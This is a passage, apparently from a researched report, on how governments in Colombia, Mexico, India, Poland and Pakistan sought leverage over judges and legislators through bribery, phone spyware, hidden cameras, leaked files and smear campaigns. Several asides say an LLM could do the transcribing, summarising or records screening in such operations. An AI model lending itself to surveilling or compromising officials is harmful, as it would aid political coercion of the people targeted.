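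| Teodolindo Avendaño | 3 June 2009 | 8 years |
| Sabas Pretelt and Diego Palacio | 15 April 2015 | 80 months each |
| Alberto Velásquez | 15 April 2015 | 60 months |

*Ex Congressman sentenced to eight years house arrest for 'Yidispolitica'* (Alsema, 2009) reports that Avendaño was to serve his sentence under house arrest. The three officials' convictions became final on 25 September 2024, more than twenty years after the vote.

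All three denied the charges. Palacio said that he had no say in the clinic's appointments, that he had talked to Medina about her children's safety, and that his meeting with Avendaño was about health policy. Their lawyers also attacked Medina's credibility, with some reason, because she had lied in her first two statements. The Corte Suprema de Justicia answered that it had found no lies in her next fifteen statements, which had led to her losing her freedom, and that the appointments, promissory notes and telephone records supported them. The court had no direct proof that the three officials had agreed to act together, and inferred it from how they divided the work.

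Uribe's own part is less clear. Medina testified in 2013 that the officials had acted on his orders and that she never had to ask for posts because people offered them (El Heraldo, *Yidis Medina insiste en que recibió dádivas por su sí*, 2013). The Supreme Court said it had no jurisdiction to decide what he had done. Uribe has denied that his government bought votes. The convictions came after the amendment had passed and he had won a second term in 2006, too late to change the result.

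### What the DAS wanted from the Supreme Court

During that second term, the Supreme Court was investigating members of Congress for ties to right-wing paramilitary groups. By 2009 about a quarter of Congress, nearly all of them government supporters, were under investigation, on trial or in prison, according to *Colombia's Domestic Spying Scandal* (Isacson, 2009). The Departamento Administrativo de Seguridad (DAS), the presidency's intelligence agency, regarded some of the judges as political opponents.

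On 12 September 2007 the agency's new director, María del Pilar Hurtado, met Bernardo Moreno, who had succeeded Velásquez in the president's office, at a club in Bogotá. According to Corte Suprema de Justicia's *SP1284-2025* (2025), they agreed that the DAS would look for evidence that drug traffickers had infiltrated the high courts. It would also watch two opposition members of Congress and the journalist Coronell. Some of this work had begun under Hurtado's predecessor, but the court found that its methods became illegal after the meeting.

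In one operation, the DAS tried to learn what the judges were going to decide. A detective, Alba Luz Flórez, recruited people who worked at the court, including a cafeteria worker and the driver of Iván Velásquez, an assistant judge on the paramilitary cases. The driver passed on news of the investigation into Mario Uribe, a congressman and cousin of the president. The cafeteria worker hid a recorder in the room where the judges met. DAS staff turned the recordings into written reports, which Hurtado sent to the presidency. The news magazine Semana reported that the DAS had also recorded 1,900 of Velásquez's telephone conversations in three months of 2008, or about twenty a day. Transcribing and summarising so many conversations took staff a lot of time, and an LLM could most obviously have taken over this part of the work.

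A second operation looked for damaging facts. Asencio Reyes, a businessman whom the DAS linked to drug trafficking, had paid for a charter flight that took several judges to the city of Neiva in June 2006. In April 2008 the DAS asked the government's financial intelligence unit for information on Reyes and on judges who had flown with him or done business with him. The unit supplied bank and financial records, including those of some judges' families, and its analysts presented their findings to Moreno and Hurtado on 24 April. The analysts had found no sign that traffickers had infiltrated the courts or that the judges had links to crime. Human analysts were able to screen the records within days because the state already held the data.

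Hurtado had the material leaked anyway, and Semana and a columnist in the newspaper El Tiempo published parts of it. The leak makes more sense as an attempt to discredit the court than to control a particular judge. The court convicted Hurtado of crimes including illegal interception and false statements about the spying, but not of blackmail.

Hurtado's agency also targeted Medina after her interview came out. At a press conference, it showed a photograph of her with a guerrilla commander, and it put the picture on posters in several towns. It paid the journalist who supplied the picture 20 million pesos from secret funds, partly to keep him quiet about the agency's role. An official who considers exposing a bribe has to expect similar treatment, though in Medina's case it came too late to stop the prosecutions.

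### Exposure, denials and convictions

Semana revealed the surveillance on 21 February 2009. Security cameras had filmed people carrying boxes and computers out of the DAS offices in early January, so some of the evidence had probably already been removed. At least 33 employees left the agency, and in July prosecutors ordered the arrest of ten officials.

Uribe's government insisted that the spying had taken place without the president's knowledge. In September 2009 Uribe spoke of "a criminal plot to discredit the government" and proposed to abolish the DAS. But Hurtado said in an interview that the inquiries into the judges had grown out of concerns Uribe had voiced. Isacson also reports that the DAS was not responsible for every recording. The acting prosecutor general found that two of his own prosecutors had tapped Iván Velásquez in 2009, after an unknown person added Velásquez's number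 to the list for an extortion case about a hardware-store owner.

In April 2015 the Supreme Court sentenced Hurtado to 14 years in prison and Moreno to eight, with three judges dissenting. On 7 May 2025 it upheld the main convictions but dropped a lesser charge because no victim had filed the required complaint. The court was in effect ruling on an operation against itself. Some of its judges stood aside for outside substitutes, which only partly removed the conflict of interest. Much of the evidence came from DAS managers who had carried out the orders and so had a motive to blame their superiors, but the court found that their accounts agreed with one another and with the documents.

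La Patria's *Corte pide se investigue a Uribe por chuzadas* reports that about 20 people have been convicted over the spying and that the court asked for an investigation of Uribe. In October 2016 the Corte Suprema de Justicia (2016) made final the conspiracy convictions of four more DAS officials, with sentences of 93 months.

### The ruling against a third term

In September 2009, while the scandal was still unfolding, Congress passed a law calling a referendum on whether Uribe could run for a third term. An anonymous DAS source told Semana that the agency had brought some of its equipment back to Bogotá to monitor members of Congress because of that vote, but nobody has confirmed the claim.

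The law then went to the Constitutional Court, a separate body from the Supreme Court, which automatically reviews any law that calls a constitutional referendum. On 26 February 2010 it struck the law down by seven votes to two. Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010) sets out the reasons. The campaign for the referendum had spent more than six times the legal limit and had taken individual donations almost thirty times the permitted size, through an association its promoters controlled. Citizens had signed a petition to let Uribe return after sitting out a term, but a Senate committee changed the question to allow a third term straight away. More fundamentally, the court held that Congress may amend the constitution but not replace it, and that a third term would damage the separation of powers and the regular alternation of presidents.

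One of its objections was that five representatives from the party Cambio Radical had voted for the referendum against a party decision they had themselves approved. The court treated their votes as invalid. If courts apply such a rule consistently, a government gains little by winning over individual members of a party that has decided to vote no.

The surveillance did not help Uribe secure a third term, and the simplest explanation is that the DAS had concentrated on the wrong court for that purpose. The operations described in the 2025 judgment targeted the Supreme Court, which tried the president's allies. To secure a third term, the agency would have had to influence the nine judges of the Constitutional Court.

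The margin was also larger than in 2004. Two judges, Mauricio González and Jorge Pretelt (not the convicted minister), dissented, so the government was three votes short of a majority. The press had also been writing about spying on judges for a year. A judge who reported a threat in February 2010 would have found many reporters ready to believe it, so exposure was much more likely than when Palacio spoke to Avendaño behind a closed door. These explanations are inferences, since no one has shown that the government tried to pressure the Constitutional Court and failed. The judges may simply have found the legal case overwhelming.

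### Mexico's missing senator

In September 2024 Mexico's governing coalition, led by the party Morena, wanted to amend the constitution so that voters would elect all judges. OnCuba News' *Comisiones del Senado aprueban reforma al Poder Judicial mexicano* (2024) reported that the amendment would also cut the Supreme Court from 11 members to nine and their terms from 15 years to 12. The Chamber of Deputies had approved it by 359 votes to 135 in the session of 3 September, according to the Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales y de Estudios Legislativos* (2024). If the Senate passed it, the amendment would go to the state legislatures, most of which Morena controlled, so the Senate was the last serious obstacle.

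Two thirds of the Senate's 128 members is 86. According to the columnist Chávez (2024), the coalition won 83 seats in the election and then persuaded two senators from the small party PRD to join it, which left it one short, with 85.

On 9 September the conservative opposition party PAN held a meeting to show its unity against the reform. Neither Senator Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez nor his father and official Senate substitute, the former Veracruz governor Miguel Ángel Yunes Linares, attended. The next day's front pages, collected by the Jefatura de Gobierno de la Ciudad de México (2024), carried speculation that Yunes Márquez would be the extra vote. One newspaper printed a count of the Senate with 85 votes for the coalition and a question mark beside one senator.

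Both men faced criminal charges, as did Yunes Márquez's brother Fernando. The PAN said that Yunes Márquez was missing and that Morena had probably coerced him, Central Municipal reported. Hours later he asked for leave on health grounds, and his father took the seat, telling senators that his son had a hip problem and would be back that afternoon. The son returned smiling and embraced colleagues, according to Plaza de Armas' *Reaparece Yunes Márquez con un abrazo guinda*. Around midnight he voted for the reform, which passed 86 to 41, according to Heraldo USA's *Judicial Reform Approved in Mexico* (2024).

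These figures add up to 127 because Daniel Barreda of the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano was absent. He was in Campeche, where he said the authorities were holding his father. His absence may have mattered as much as Yunes Márquez's vote. Plaza de Armas' *Aprueban Morena y aliados reforma judicial en Senado* reported that the president of the Senate told members the reform needed two thirds of the votes, which is 85 of 127 when rounded up. Under that rule, with Barreda absent, the coalition's own 85 votes would have been enough even if Yunes Márquez had voted no. Newspapers called Yunes Márquez "senator 86", and his vote would also have been enough if Barreda had attended and voted no.

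### The allegations and the two readings of the reform

Mexico News Daily's *Senate approves AMLO's judicial reform to overhaul Mexico's judiciary* reports that several people suspected the Yunes family had agreed to support the reform if the authorities dropped the charges against all three men. The timing is consistent with a deal, but Yunes Márquez had been a rival of Morena, and a politician in legal trouble may decide without any deal that he is safer siding with the government. The suspicion becomes stronger if prosecutors drop such charges, though weak cases also collapse without a deal. Even if they continue, there may have been a deal that the government broke.

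Other opposition politicians said they had also been pressured. Chávez (2024) wrote in a column of 11 September that the leader of the PRI party claimed the electoral institute had changed a draft decision on his re-election as party leader to make him deliver his senators' votes. He refused, and the party voted against. The daily press summary of Mexico's Supreme Court listed reports of possible pressure on the Yuneses next to Barreda's complaint about his father (SCJN 2024). None of this is the kind of proof that Colombian courts had against Pretelt and Palacio. The PAN began to expel both Yuneses the next day, without waiting for proof.

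Morena presented the reform as a way to make courts answer to the people. According to La Jornada's *¡La reforma va!* (2024), president-elect Claudia Sheinbaum stressed that the coalition had proposed it before the election campaign. Voters who gave the coalition its large majorities could therefore have known what it intended. Critics thought the reform would remove a limit on the government, and an association of federal judges told the United Nations that it would concentrate all three branches of the state in one person.

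Both readings can be partly right. Elections may give judges a legitimacy they lacked, but a party that dominates Congress and most states is also well placed to get its preferred candidates elected. If it succeeds, the courts stop being an independent veto player, as happens when a leader packs a court. One senator's vote or absence was therefore enough for the coalition to start replacing all the judges, without needing leverage over each of them.

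### Leverage was scarcer than information about votes

In both countries, anyone who followed the news could see where the missing vote might come from. Coronell worked it out in Colombia, and a Mexican newspaper printed the count. Software that predicts how legislators will vote would have added little to what either government knew. They needed a way to sway a particular person. Colombia's ministers could offer public jobs, and if the allegations are true, the Mexican authorities could offer relief from prosecution. AI cannot supply either of these to someone who lacks power over appointments or prosecutors.

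Still, leverage partly determines who the pivotal official is. The coalition in Mexico could have used the vote of any of the 43 senators outside it, and Yunes Márquez stood out partly because of the charges against him. With better information on the other 42, it might have had more people to choose from, and inexpensive records screening could supply such information. Screening can also find nothing useful, as happened when the DAS obtained the judges' bank records.

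## Phone spyware and personal files: India and Poland, 2017 to 2026

Colombia's intelligence agency, the DAS, had to recruit a driver and a cafeteria worker to learn what Supreme Court judges were saying. Within ten years, governments could buy spyware that copied such conversations from an official's phone. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells only to governments. Polish prosecutors have counted the people the state used it on, but India's government has refused to disclose whether it used Pegasus.

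### What Pegasus takes from a phone

Experts from Poland's Internal Security Agency examined Pegasus for prosecutors and reported in October 2026. According to Antena 3's *Scandalul Pegasus în Polonia* (2026), they found that it could collect emails, text and chat messages, calls, browsing history, calendars, contact lists, photographs, other files and location data. The operator could also take screenshots and record live sound and video.

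A wiretap records what people say on one line from the day it starts, and it cannot read encrypted messages. Spyware can, because it reads them on the phone itself, where they appear in plain text. It can also copy messages written years before anyone took an interest in the phone's owner. A planted camera covers one room, and someone has to get in to install it, but spyware goes wherever the phone goes, and most people take their phones to every meeting.

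However, the buyer depends on the seller. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA), which ran the system, lacked the passwords to some administrator accounts, and only NSO controlled the server that infected phones. The data passed through servers in several countries. The experts concluded that NSO had technical access to the material, but did not establish that it had looked at any. Infokava's *Tusk says Poland's previous government wiretapped him with Pegasus* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk says the company had full access, and that a former deputy justice minister calls this claim "fake". Either way, a government that spies on its own judges with such a tool increases its risk of exposure, because a foreign company may be able to find out.

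The Polish inquiries have disclosed a sum for the purchase but no price per target. RMF24's *Żurek ujawnia* puts the contribution from a justice ministry fund at 25 million zlotys. Polish agencies used Pegasus on 578 people, so the contribution comes to about 43,000 zlotys per person, or roughly $12,000 at the exchange rate of late 2017. The true average was higher, because the fund paid only part of the price and the figure excludes the cost of the staff who listened to and read the material. Montesinos spent more than $12,000 on a senior judge every three months, so the cost of the spyware would hardly deter a government that needs one particular vote.

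A government can use the contents of a phone to learn its opponents' plans, to collect compromising material on an official, or to discredit the owner by leaking what it finds. Leaks are public, but evidence of the other two uses usually has to come from agency files or from victims who speak up, and people who have given in to blackmail have strong reasons to stay silent.

### The leaked list in India

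In 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories, a non-profit in Paris, had obtained the list and shared it with partners including the Indian news site The Wire. The journalists understood it as a list of people of interest to NSO's government clients. About 300 of the numbers were Indian.

A number's presence on the list does not show that anyone infected the phone or tried to. Finding that out requires a forensic examination, and the project could examine only a small share of the phones. NewsClick's *Names of Former EC Lavasa, Rahul Gandhi, Prashant Kishor Revealed* reports clear signs of targeting by Pegasus on 37 phones, ten of them Indian. According to DW's *Pegasus spyware reports rock Indian democracy*, analysts could not tell whether others had been targeted, including the phones of the opposition leader Rahul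 Gandhi and two associates. The list also contained the numbers of two ministers in Prime Minister Narendra Modi's own government. Montesinos had also listened to his allies, but nobody has established who selected these numbers or why.

Ashok Lavasa, one of three members of the Election Commission, was the listed official closest to having a deciding vote. During the 2019 general election, the commission considered complaints that Modi had broken the campaign code of conduct, and only Lavasa found a violation. A few weeks later, according to The Wire's review of the records, somebody selected his number as a candidate for surveillance.

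The other two commissioners had already outvoted him, so spying on him could not have changed those decisions. He was a more important target for the future because he was on course to become the next chief election commissioner, as The India Forum's *Why the Pegasus Snooping is a Hacking of India’s Democracy* points out. The list also contained the journalist who had reported his objections and a member of an election watchdog. These names would fit a search for the source of a leak at least as well as a search for compromising material.

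The Leaflet's *Pegasus exposes government complicity in surveillance*, an opinion piece, says that tax and financial-crime agencies pursued Lavasa's family after his dissent. If they did so because of the dissent, the leverage came from the government's power to investigate, which it could use without reading his messages. He left the commission in 2020 for a post at the Asian Development Bank, before his turn as chief. Neither the listing nor the investigations have been shown to be the reason he left.

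DW also names a former Supreme Court employee on the list who, in April 2019, had accused Ranjan Gogoi, then chief justice, of a sexual offence. Gogoi denied the accusation. Her messages might have interested someone who wanted to protect him, put pressure on him or follow the scandal. The list does not show why her number was selected or link its selection to any ruling.

### The fall of Karnataka's government

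In the southern state of Karnataka, Congress and the Janata Dal (Secular) governed in coalition under Chief Minister H. D. Kumaraswamy. Seventeen legislators revolted in 2019, and Kumaraswamy lost a vote of confidence on 23 July, as Scroll.in's *Pegasus* recounts. Modi's party, the BJP, then took power in the state.

The Wire found that, in the run-up to this, an unidentified NSO client had selected the phone numbers of the deputy chief minister, G. Parameshwara, and of the personal secretaries of Kumaraswamy and his predecessor Siddaramaiah. All three worked with the leaders who were trying to hold the coalition together. Anyone reading their phones could have learned which rebels the coalition still hoped to win back and what it was offering them. This looks like spying to learn the coalition's plans, since blackmail would have made more sense against the wavering legislators themselves.

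The Federal reports that the defectors joined the BJP and won re-election, and that some became ministers. The two defeated parties said the BJP had managed the defections with help from the national government. A ministerial post is reason enough for an ambitious legislator to change sides, even without spyware. NDTV's *Pegasus Used In Karnataka To Collapse Our Government, Says Congress* notes that no evidence establishes whether anyone hacked the phones.

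The evidence of an intrusion is firmer in West Bengal. Amnesty International's Security Lab found that someone had hacked the phone of the political strategist Prashant Kishor in the middle of the state election, The Federal reported. Kishor had no vote in any court or legislature, but his phone was a likely place to find the campaign plans of the party he advised, which opposed the BJP.

### What the Indian Supreme Court's committee found

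In October 2021 India's Supreme Court appointed a technical committee, supervised by the retired judge R. V. Raveendran, to examine the allegations. The committee reported in August 2022. According to The Leaflet, it found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not say that any of it was Pegasus. The court received the report under seal and disclosed its main findings at a hearing.

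This finding does not contradict the earlier forensic tests, since the two groups may have examined different phones, and it does not show that the government never used Pegasus. Jain (2022), in *No Conclusive Proof Of Pegasus on 29 Phones Examined*, reported that the government refused to tell the committee whether it had used the spyware, the same position it had taken in court. According to The Wire (2022), when Chief Justice N. V. Ramana said that the government had not cooperated, its lawyer replied, "I am not aware of that."

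An Indian agency would be the obvious client for most of the Indian numbers, but given the government's silence, this remains an inference. No vote or ruling in India has been traced to the spyware.

### Poland's 578 targets

Polish officials have disclosed far more, because the government changed. The national-conservative party Law and Justice (PiS) governed from 2015 to 2023 and bought Pegasus in 2017. A coalition led by Tusk took over in December 2023 and began to investigate.

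In April 2024 the prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that the CBA, the Internal Security Agency and military counterintelligence had used Pegasus in the cases of 578 people between 2017 and 2022 (The Independent). The annual number rose from six people in 2017 to 140 in 2019, an election year, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in Slashdot's *Pegasus Spyware Used on Hundreds of People, Says Poland's Prosecutor General*. It peaked at 162 in 2021 (TVN24, *Prosecutor General*), and subtracting the earlier years from the total leaves nine for 2022. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Pegasus on Polish phones in 2021, and this exposure may explain the drop.

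Not all of the 578 people were political targets. By December 2026, prosecutors had recognised 44 injured parties, including Tusk's daughter, whom the agencies had overheard through the family's lawyer. Three of the known cases involve people whose work mattered to PiS.

- Krzysztof Brejza, later a senator, ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election, during which an agency hacked his phone. State television published messages of his and later received an order to apologise, as Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026) recalls. Access to his phone could reveal campaign plans, while the broadcasts served to discredit him. PiS won the election, but nobody can measure what either contributed.
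- Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor, opened an inquiry in April 2020 into whether it was safe to hold a presidential election during the pandemic. Her superiors closed it the same day. They could overrule her openly and had no need of compromat to stop the inquiry. Her phone was hacked that summer.
- Beata Morawiec is a judge whom the current prosecutor general, Waldemar Żurek, lists among the injured parties. He has not linked the surveillance to any ruling of hers.

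### The lawyer's recordings

The most serious recent allegation concerns Roman Giertych, the Tusk family's lawyer. Żurek says that Bogdan Święczkowski, then national prosecutor, asked for surveillance of Giertych and then, in June 2020, had a subordinate demand the recordings from the CBA. According to Żurek, Święczkowski ordered copies of 15 discs of Giertych's conversations with his clients on 17 November 2020. Żurek also says that Święczkowski received weekly summaries of the calls. An LLM could now do most of the work of summarizing them.

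One copy turned up in 2025, and a television station close to PiS broadcast excerpts, according to Haberler's *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (2026). The recordings included conversations from 2019 between Giertych and Tusk, who was then president of the European Council and had become prime minister by the time of the broadcast. Material collected to follow an opponent's plans can therefore be leaked years later.

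Święczkowski denies that anyone tapped Tusk or his family, and says that Tusk and Żurek are lying (24Kurier's *Pegasusem inwigilowano m.in. Radosława Sikorskiego oraz najbliższych Donalda Tuska*). No public evidence shows that Tusk's own phone was infected (Antena 3's *Donald Tusk spune că israelienii din spatele programului spion „Pegasus” au avut*, 2026), but a tap on a lawyer's phone also records the client on the call, so the two sides may partly be talking about different things.

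### The inquiries and PiS's defence

PiS says that the agencies used Pegasus against crime and threats to national security, always with a court's approval. Early in the new government's own investigation, the Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości, Poland's justice ministry, told a member of parliament that every operation examined by then had had a court's prior consent.

The dispute is therefore mostly about whether that consent was enough. Magdalena Sroka, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, said the police had concluded in 2017 that Polish law did not allow the use of such a system, and that the CBA had never applied for the required security accreditation. RMF24's *Kopie 15 płyt ze śledztwa dla Święczkowskiego. Żurek alarmował w Sejmie* reports that other services at first refused to use it because they thought it unsafe. Consent would also be a weak protection if a judge approved what looked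 like an ordinary wiretap without knowing the tool could copy a whole phone.

The inquiry held 131 sittings and heard 77 witnesses. Parliament debated the final report on 1 December 2026, and PiS politicians called it political revenge. Michał Woś, a former deputy justice minister, told the chamber that the inquiry was illegal because the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against it (Fronda's *Komisja Sroki i histeryczny wpis Tuska. Atak na rząd PiS* (2026)). In a separate criminal investigation, prosecutors have named nine suspects.

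| Person | Position under PiS | State of the case in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michał Woś | Deputy justice minister | Indicted in October 2025 over the 25 million zlotys |
| Piotr P. and Maciej Materka | Heads of the Internal Security Agency and military counterintelligence | Charged in February 2026 with approving Pegasus despite its legal defects; both deny wrongdoing |
| Jarosław Szymczyk | Chief of police | Charged in November 2026 with failing to protect classified data; denies it |
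| Bogdan Święczkowski | National prosecutor | Immunity lifted on 17 November 2026; charges expected; denies wrongdoing |
| Zbigniew Ziobro | Justice minister and prosecutor general | Prosecutors have asked parliament to lift his immunity |

Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026) describes the February charges, and Rzeczpospolita's *Były szef policji miał wiedzieć o problemach z Pegasusem. Usłyszał zarzut* (2026) describes those against the former police chief. Most of the charges concern money, approvals and data security. The cases against Święczkowski and Ziobro are closer to politics because they concern what the two men did with the material. No one in these cases is accused of using a recording to make a judge or legislator vote a certain way.

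The case against Święczkowski is also part of a struggle over the Constitutional Tribunal, a court that can block the government. He had become its president, which Tusk calls his reward. At the end of October 2026, judges elected by the current parliament took control of the Tribunal's building and suspended him from his duties, and in November they lifted his immunity. Rzeczpospolita's *TK* (2026) describes a dispute over whether he can appeal. The prosecution may be well founded, but it also helps the current government against the head of a court that had ruled against it.

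### Personnel files and the smear campaign against judges

Poland's best-documented operation against judges apparently needed no spyware. The justice ministry keeps personnel files on judges, known as green folders. Prosecutors suspect Łukasz Piebiak, the deputy minister responsible for the courts until 2019, of misusing these files against judges who criticised the government's court reforms. According to OKO.press' *Sędzia Piebiak ma drugą dyscyplinarkę* (2026), Piebiak gave files to Jakub Iwaniec, a judge working at the ministry, who screened them manually and made notes on anything that might be usable. Details from the files then appeared in right-wing media and online.

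Emilia Szmydt, who posted under the name Mała Emi ("Little Emi"), spread much of the abuse. In June 2018 she sent judges across the country a letter about the private life and career of Krystian Markiewicz, the head of the judges' association Iustitia. He says its claims are false. Prosecutors believe Szmydt and Piebiak decided together to send it, and that Piebiak supplied Markiewicz's home address. Iwaniec had reservations about the letter but gave her the judges' email addresses, according to OKO.press' *Starcie Żurka z Piebiakiem ws. afery hejterskiej. To pierwsze takie zeznania* (2026). A Twitter account set up on a ministry computer later took over her role.

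The letter was a leak meant to discredit Markiewicz, whether or not its contents were true. It could no longer be used to threaten him, but it could still intimidate any judge who received it and imagined being next. That effect probably weakened in August 2019, when Szmydt helped the news site Onet expose the campaign and Piebiak lost his post. As in Peru, the evidence came from someone inside the operation.

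The legal cases have moved slowly. In July 2024 prosecutors asked a disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court to lift Piebiak's immunity so that they could bring 19 charges. By June 2026 the chamber had not decided. Prosecutors added three proposed charges on 1 October, according to OKO.press' *Nowe zarzuty karne dla sędziego Piebiaka. Prokuratura wystąpiła o uchylenie immunitetu* (2026). A disciplinary officer has also brought professional charges against Piebiak, and in July against Iwaniec and two other judges, according to Dobrzyński's *Nowe zarzuty w sprawie afery hejterskiej* (2026). Markiewicz's civil suit against Piebiak, Iwaniec and the ministry, which the two men are contesting, reached public testimony in April 2026.

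Żurek was a target of the campaign when he was a judge, and he is suing Piebiak for damages. As prosecutor general, he is also in charge of the prosecutors pursuing Piebiak. The defendants can reasonably complain about this conflict of interest, though it does not make the evidence false.

The campaign hurt its targets without removing them from public life. Markiewicz testified that acquaintances still ask him about the letter, but he is now a judge of the Constitutional Tribunal. No judge is known to have changed a ruling because of the campaign, although no one could tell if a judge had quietly become more careful. PiS influenced the courts more dependably by changing how judges were appointed. The chamber that has not yet decided the request about Piebiak consists mostly of judges who owe their seats to that change.

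## Pakistan, 2019 to 2026: hidden cameras, leaked calls and two constitutional amendments

Pakistan's government also changed how judges were appointed, after years of alleged pressure on individual judges. The pressure and the change were close enough in time to raise the question of whether one caused the other. Most of the accusations concern Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the Pakistani military's spy agency. The military broke with Prime Minister Imran Khan in 2022, and the courts later jailed him. His party, PTI, became the main opposition to the coalition that Shehbaz Sharif has led since March 2024.

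### Arshad Malik and the two videos

In December 2018 Arshad Malik, an anti-corruption court judge, convicted Shehbaz Sharif's brother Nawaz, a former prime minister, in a case about the Al-Azizia steel mills. At a press conference the following July, Nawaz's daughter Maryam played a video in which Malik seemed to confess that others had pressured and blackmailed him into the verdict. Malik denied it in a letter to the chief justice of the Islamabad High Court, according to The Express Tribune's *Videogate*.

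Malik then swore an affidavit with nearly the opposite story. The columnist Rasool, in *Arshad Malik Saga II*, quotes its claim that Sharif's family and associates had tried to obtain an acquittal by offering him "a hefty sum" and blackmailing him with a different video, a doctored sexual one recorded in secret. Both sides had strong reasons to lie. Compromising material secured the conviction of a former prime minister if the Sharifs were right, but failed to prevent it if Malik was.

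No court settled the matter. Dawn's *SC admonishes judge Malik for misconduct* reported that in August 2019 the Supreme Court declined to rule on the effects of the press-conference video because Sharif's appeal was still pending in the Islamabad High Court. The Lahore High Court dismissed Malik in July 2020. In OCCRP's *Dismissal of Nawaz Sharif's Judge Could Set the ex PM Free* (2020), an official said he was dismissed for meeting privately with people connected to a pending case, which was a breach regardless of who had blackmailed him. Malik died later that year, and in 2023 the Islamabad High Court acquitted Sharif.

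### The letter of March 2024

The Islamabad High Court hears many of the cases that matter most to the federal government, including more than 100 against Khan. Any judge there who thought of going public about manipulation of the courts had in mind the example of a former colleague, Shaukat Aziz Siddiqui. In a 2018 speech, he accused the ISI's chief of manipulating court decisions. He was removed on the recommendation of the Supreme Judicial Council, the body that disciplines judges. The Supreme Court did not rule his removal illegal until March 2024, and by then he could return only to the status of a retired judge.

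Less than a week after that ruling, six of the court's eight judges wrote to the council. They were Babar Sattar, Saman Rafat Imtiaz, Mohsin Akhtar Kayani, Arbab Muhammad Tahir, Tariq Mehmood Jahangiri and Sardar Ejaz Ishaq Khan. They described seven incidents in which, they said, intelligence officers had tried to influence cases. Dawn reported the main ones.

The clearest attempt to sway a deciding vote involved a petition to disqualify Khan from office for allegedly concealing a daughter. Two of the three judges thought the court should not hear it. According to the letter, ISI operatives pressured both through friends and relatives, and one was hospitalised with high blood pressure from the stress. The court's chief justice told his colleagues that a senior ISI officer had promised that nobody from the agency would approach them, but the six wrote that the interference continued.

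According to the letter, armed men who said they were from the ISI abducted another judge's brother-in-law, gave him electric shocks and made him record false allegations on video, after which the judge faced a complaint to the council and a media campaign for the judge's resignation. In Peru, the authorities had pursued Delia Revoredo's husband because she had immunity. A relative is an easier target for a government that cannot act against a judge directly, and a forced statement can provide fabricated compromising material when a search of the judge's own life finds none.

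During routine maintenance, one judge found cameras hidden in the drawing room and bedroom of his official residence. The equipment held private videos of him and his family. This is the best-supported allegation because there was physical evidence, but nobody established who had installed the cameras. The judges also complained that the tax records of at least one of them had been investigated to secure a particular outcome. An LLM could do much of that records screening, but it could not have kidnapped anyone or entered the residence to install cameras.

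The ISI, the military's media wing and the law ministry did not answer Al Jazeera's questions for *Judges vs spies*, though the military had repeatedly denied interfering in that year's election. The men who took the brother-in-law may have lied about who they worked for, and the evidence for several other incidents is the judges' own word. Still, six senior judges signed the same account and had little to gain from it.

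### What the Supreme Court did with it

Chief Justice Qazi Faez Isa acted quickly at first. On the day he received the letter, he heard all the Islamabad judges individually in a meeting of over two and a half hours. Two days later he met Prime Minister Sharif, who endorsed his views on judicial independence and agreed to ask the cabinet for an inquiry commission under a retired judge, according to a statement released by the Press Information Department (2024). The government would thus have chosen who investigated its own intelligence officers. The former chief justice appointed to head the commission withdrew, and on 1 April the Supreme Court took up the case itself with a bench of seven, as The Standard's *Supreme Court takes Suo Motu Notice of Letter Penned by IHC Judges* reported.

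By 7 May only six judges remained on the bench. Justice Athar Minallah said the truth had been "hidden for 76 years", the age of the country, according to Asia News Network's *Islamabad High Court judges' letter* (2024). The court had asked the high courts, the lawyers' associations and the government for proposals. *Govt not to file suggestions on judges' letter* (Abbasi, 2024) cited unnamed sources who said the government would not submit any. The case then stalled. A year and a half after the letter, a contributor to JURIST described a "takeover" of the Islamabad court instead of reforms (*Pakistan dispatch*, 2025).

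### The audio leaks case

While the Supreme Court was considering the letter, Justice Babar Sattar, one of the six, was hearing a case about the state's ability to listen to telephone calls. Recordings of private calls, including some by Khan and his wife, Bushra Bibi, had appeared on social media before the February 2024 election. She and Najam Saqib, the son of a former chief justice, had petitioned the Islamabad High Court over such leaks, and Sattar wanted to know who could have made the recordings.

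No agency admitted to it. The ISI told the court that it lacked the capacity to trace the source of leaked material on social media, according to Aaj News' *ISI 'lacks' capacity to find out source of information*. The telephone companies disclosed that the telecoms regulator had told them to "finance, import, and install" a Lawful Intercept Management System at a surveillance centre for certain agencies to use, Dawn reported. Sattar found that the system had no legal basis and that anyone who used it against citizens might be committing a crime. His order, reproduced in The News' *IHC issues contempt notices to PTA in audio leaks case*, also records that neither the government nor any agency could say who was tapping telephones or how the recordings reached the media.

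The system could cover at most about 2 per cent of subscribers at any one time, which is more than 4 million people (The Friday Times' *Govt hands ISI keys to mass surveillance system*). The companies' disclosure does not show that the agencies were watching that many people. The court did not establish that the leaked recordings came from this system.

In spring 2024, during the case, social media accounts published personal data about Sattar's family, including the United States residence permits of his wife and children. He told his chief justice that security officials had sent him a message to back off from examining the surveillance system. The attorney general denied this and said that the officials had only asked to brief the judge in private. Several state bodies also asked Sattar to withdraw from the case. He refused and, Dawn reported, wrote that such requests were increasingly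 being paired with efforts to scandalise a judge. Nobody has shown who published the data, but an ordinary critic can't look up immigration records. The purpose was probably to discredit him or to warn him that more might come out.

On 29 May he barred the telephone companies from recording calls for surveillance. In July the government issued a notification authorising the ISI to intercept communications (Global Voices, *Pakistan's intelligence agencies gain legal cover for surveillance*, 2024). This supplied the legal basis he had found missing. In August two Supreme Court judges, Aminuddin Khan and Naeem Akhtar Afghan, suspended his orders as beyond his powers and stopped him from taking the case further (Dawn).

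### Listening to four million people, or to eighty

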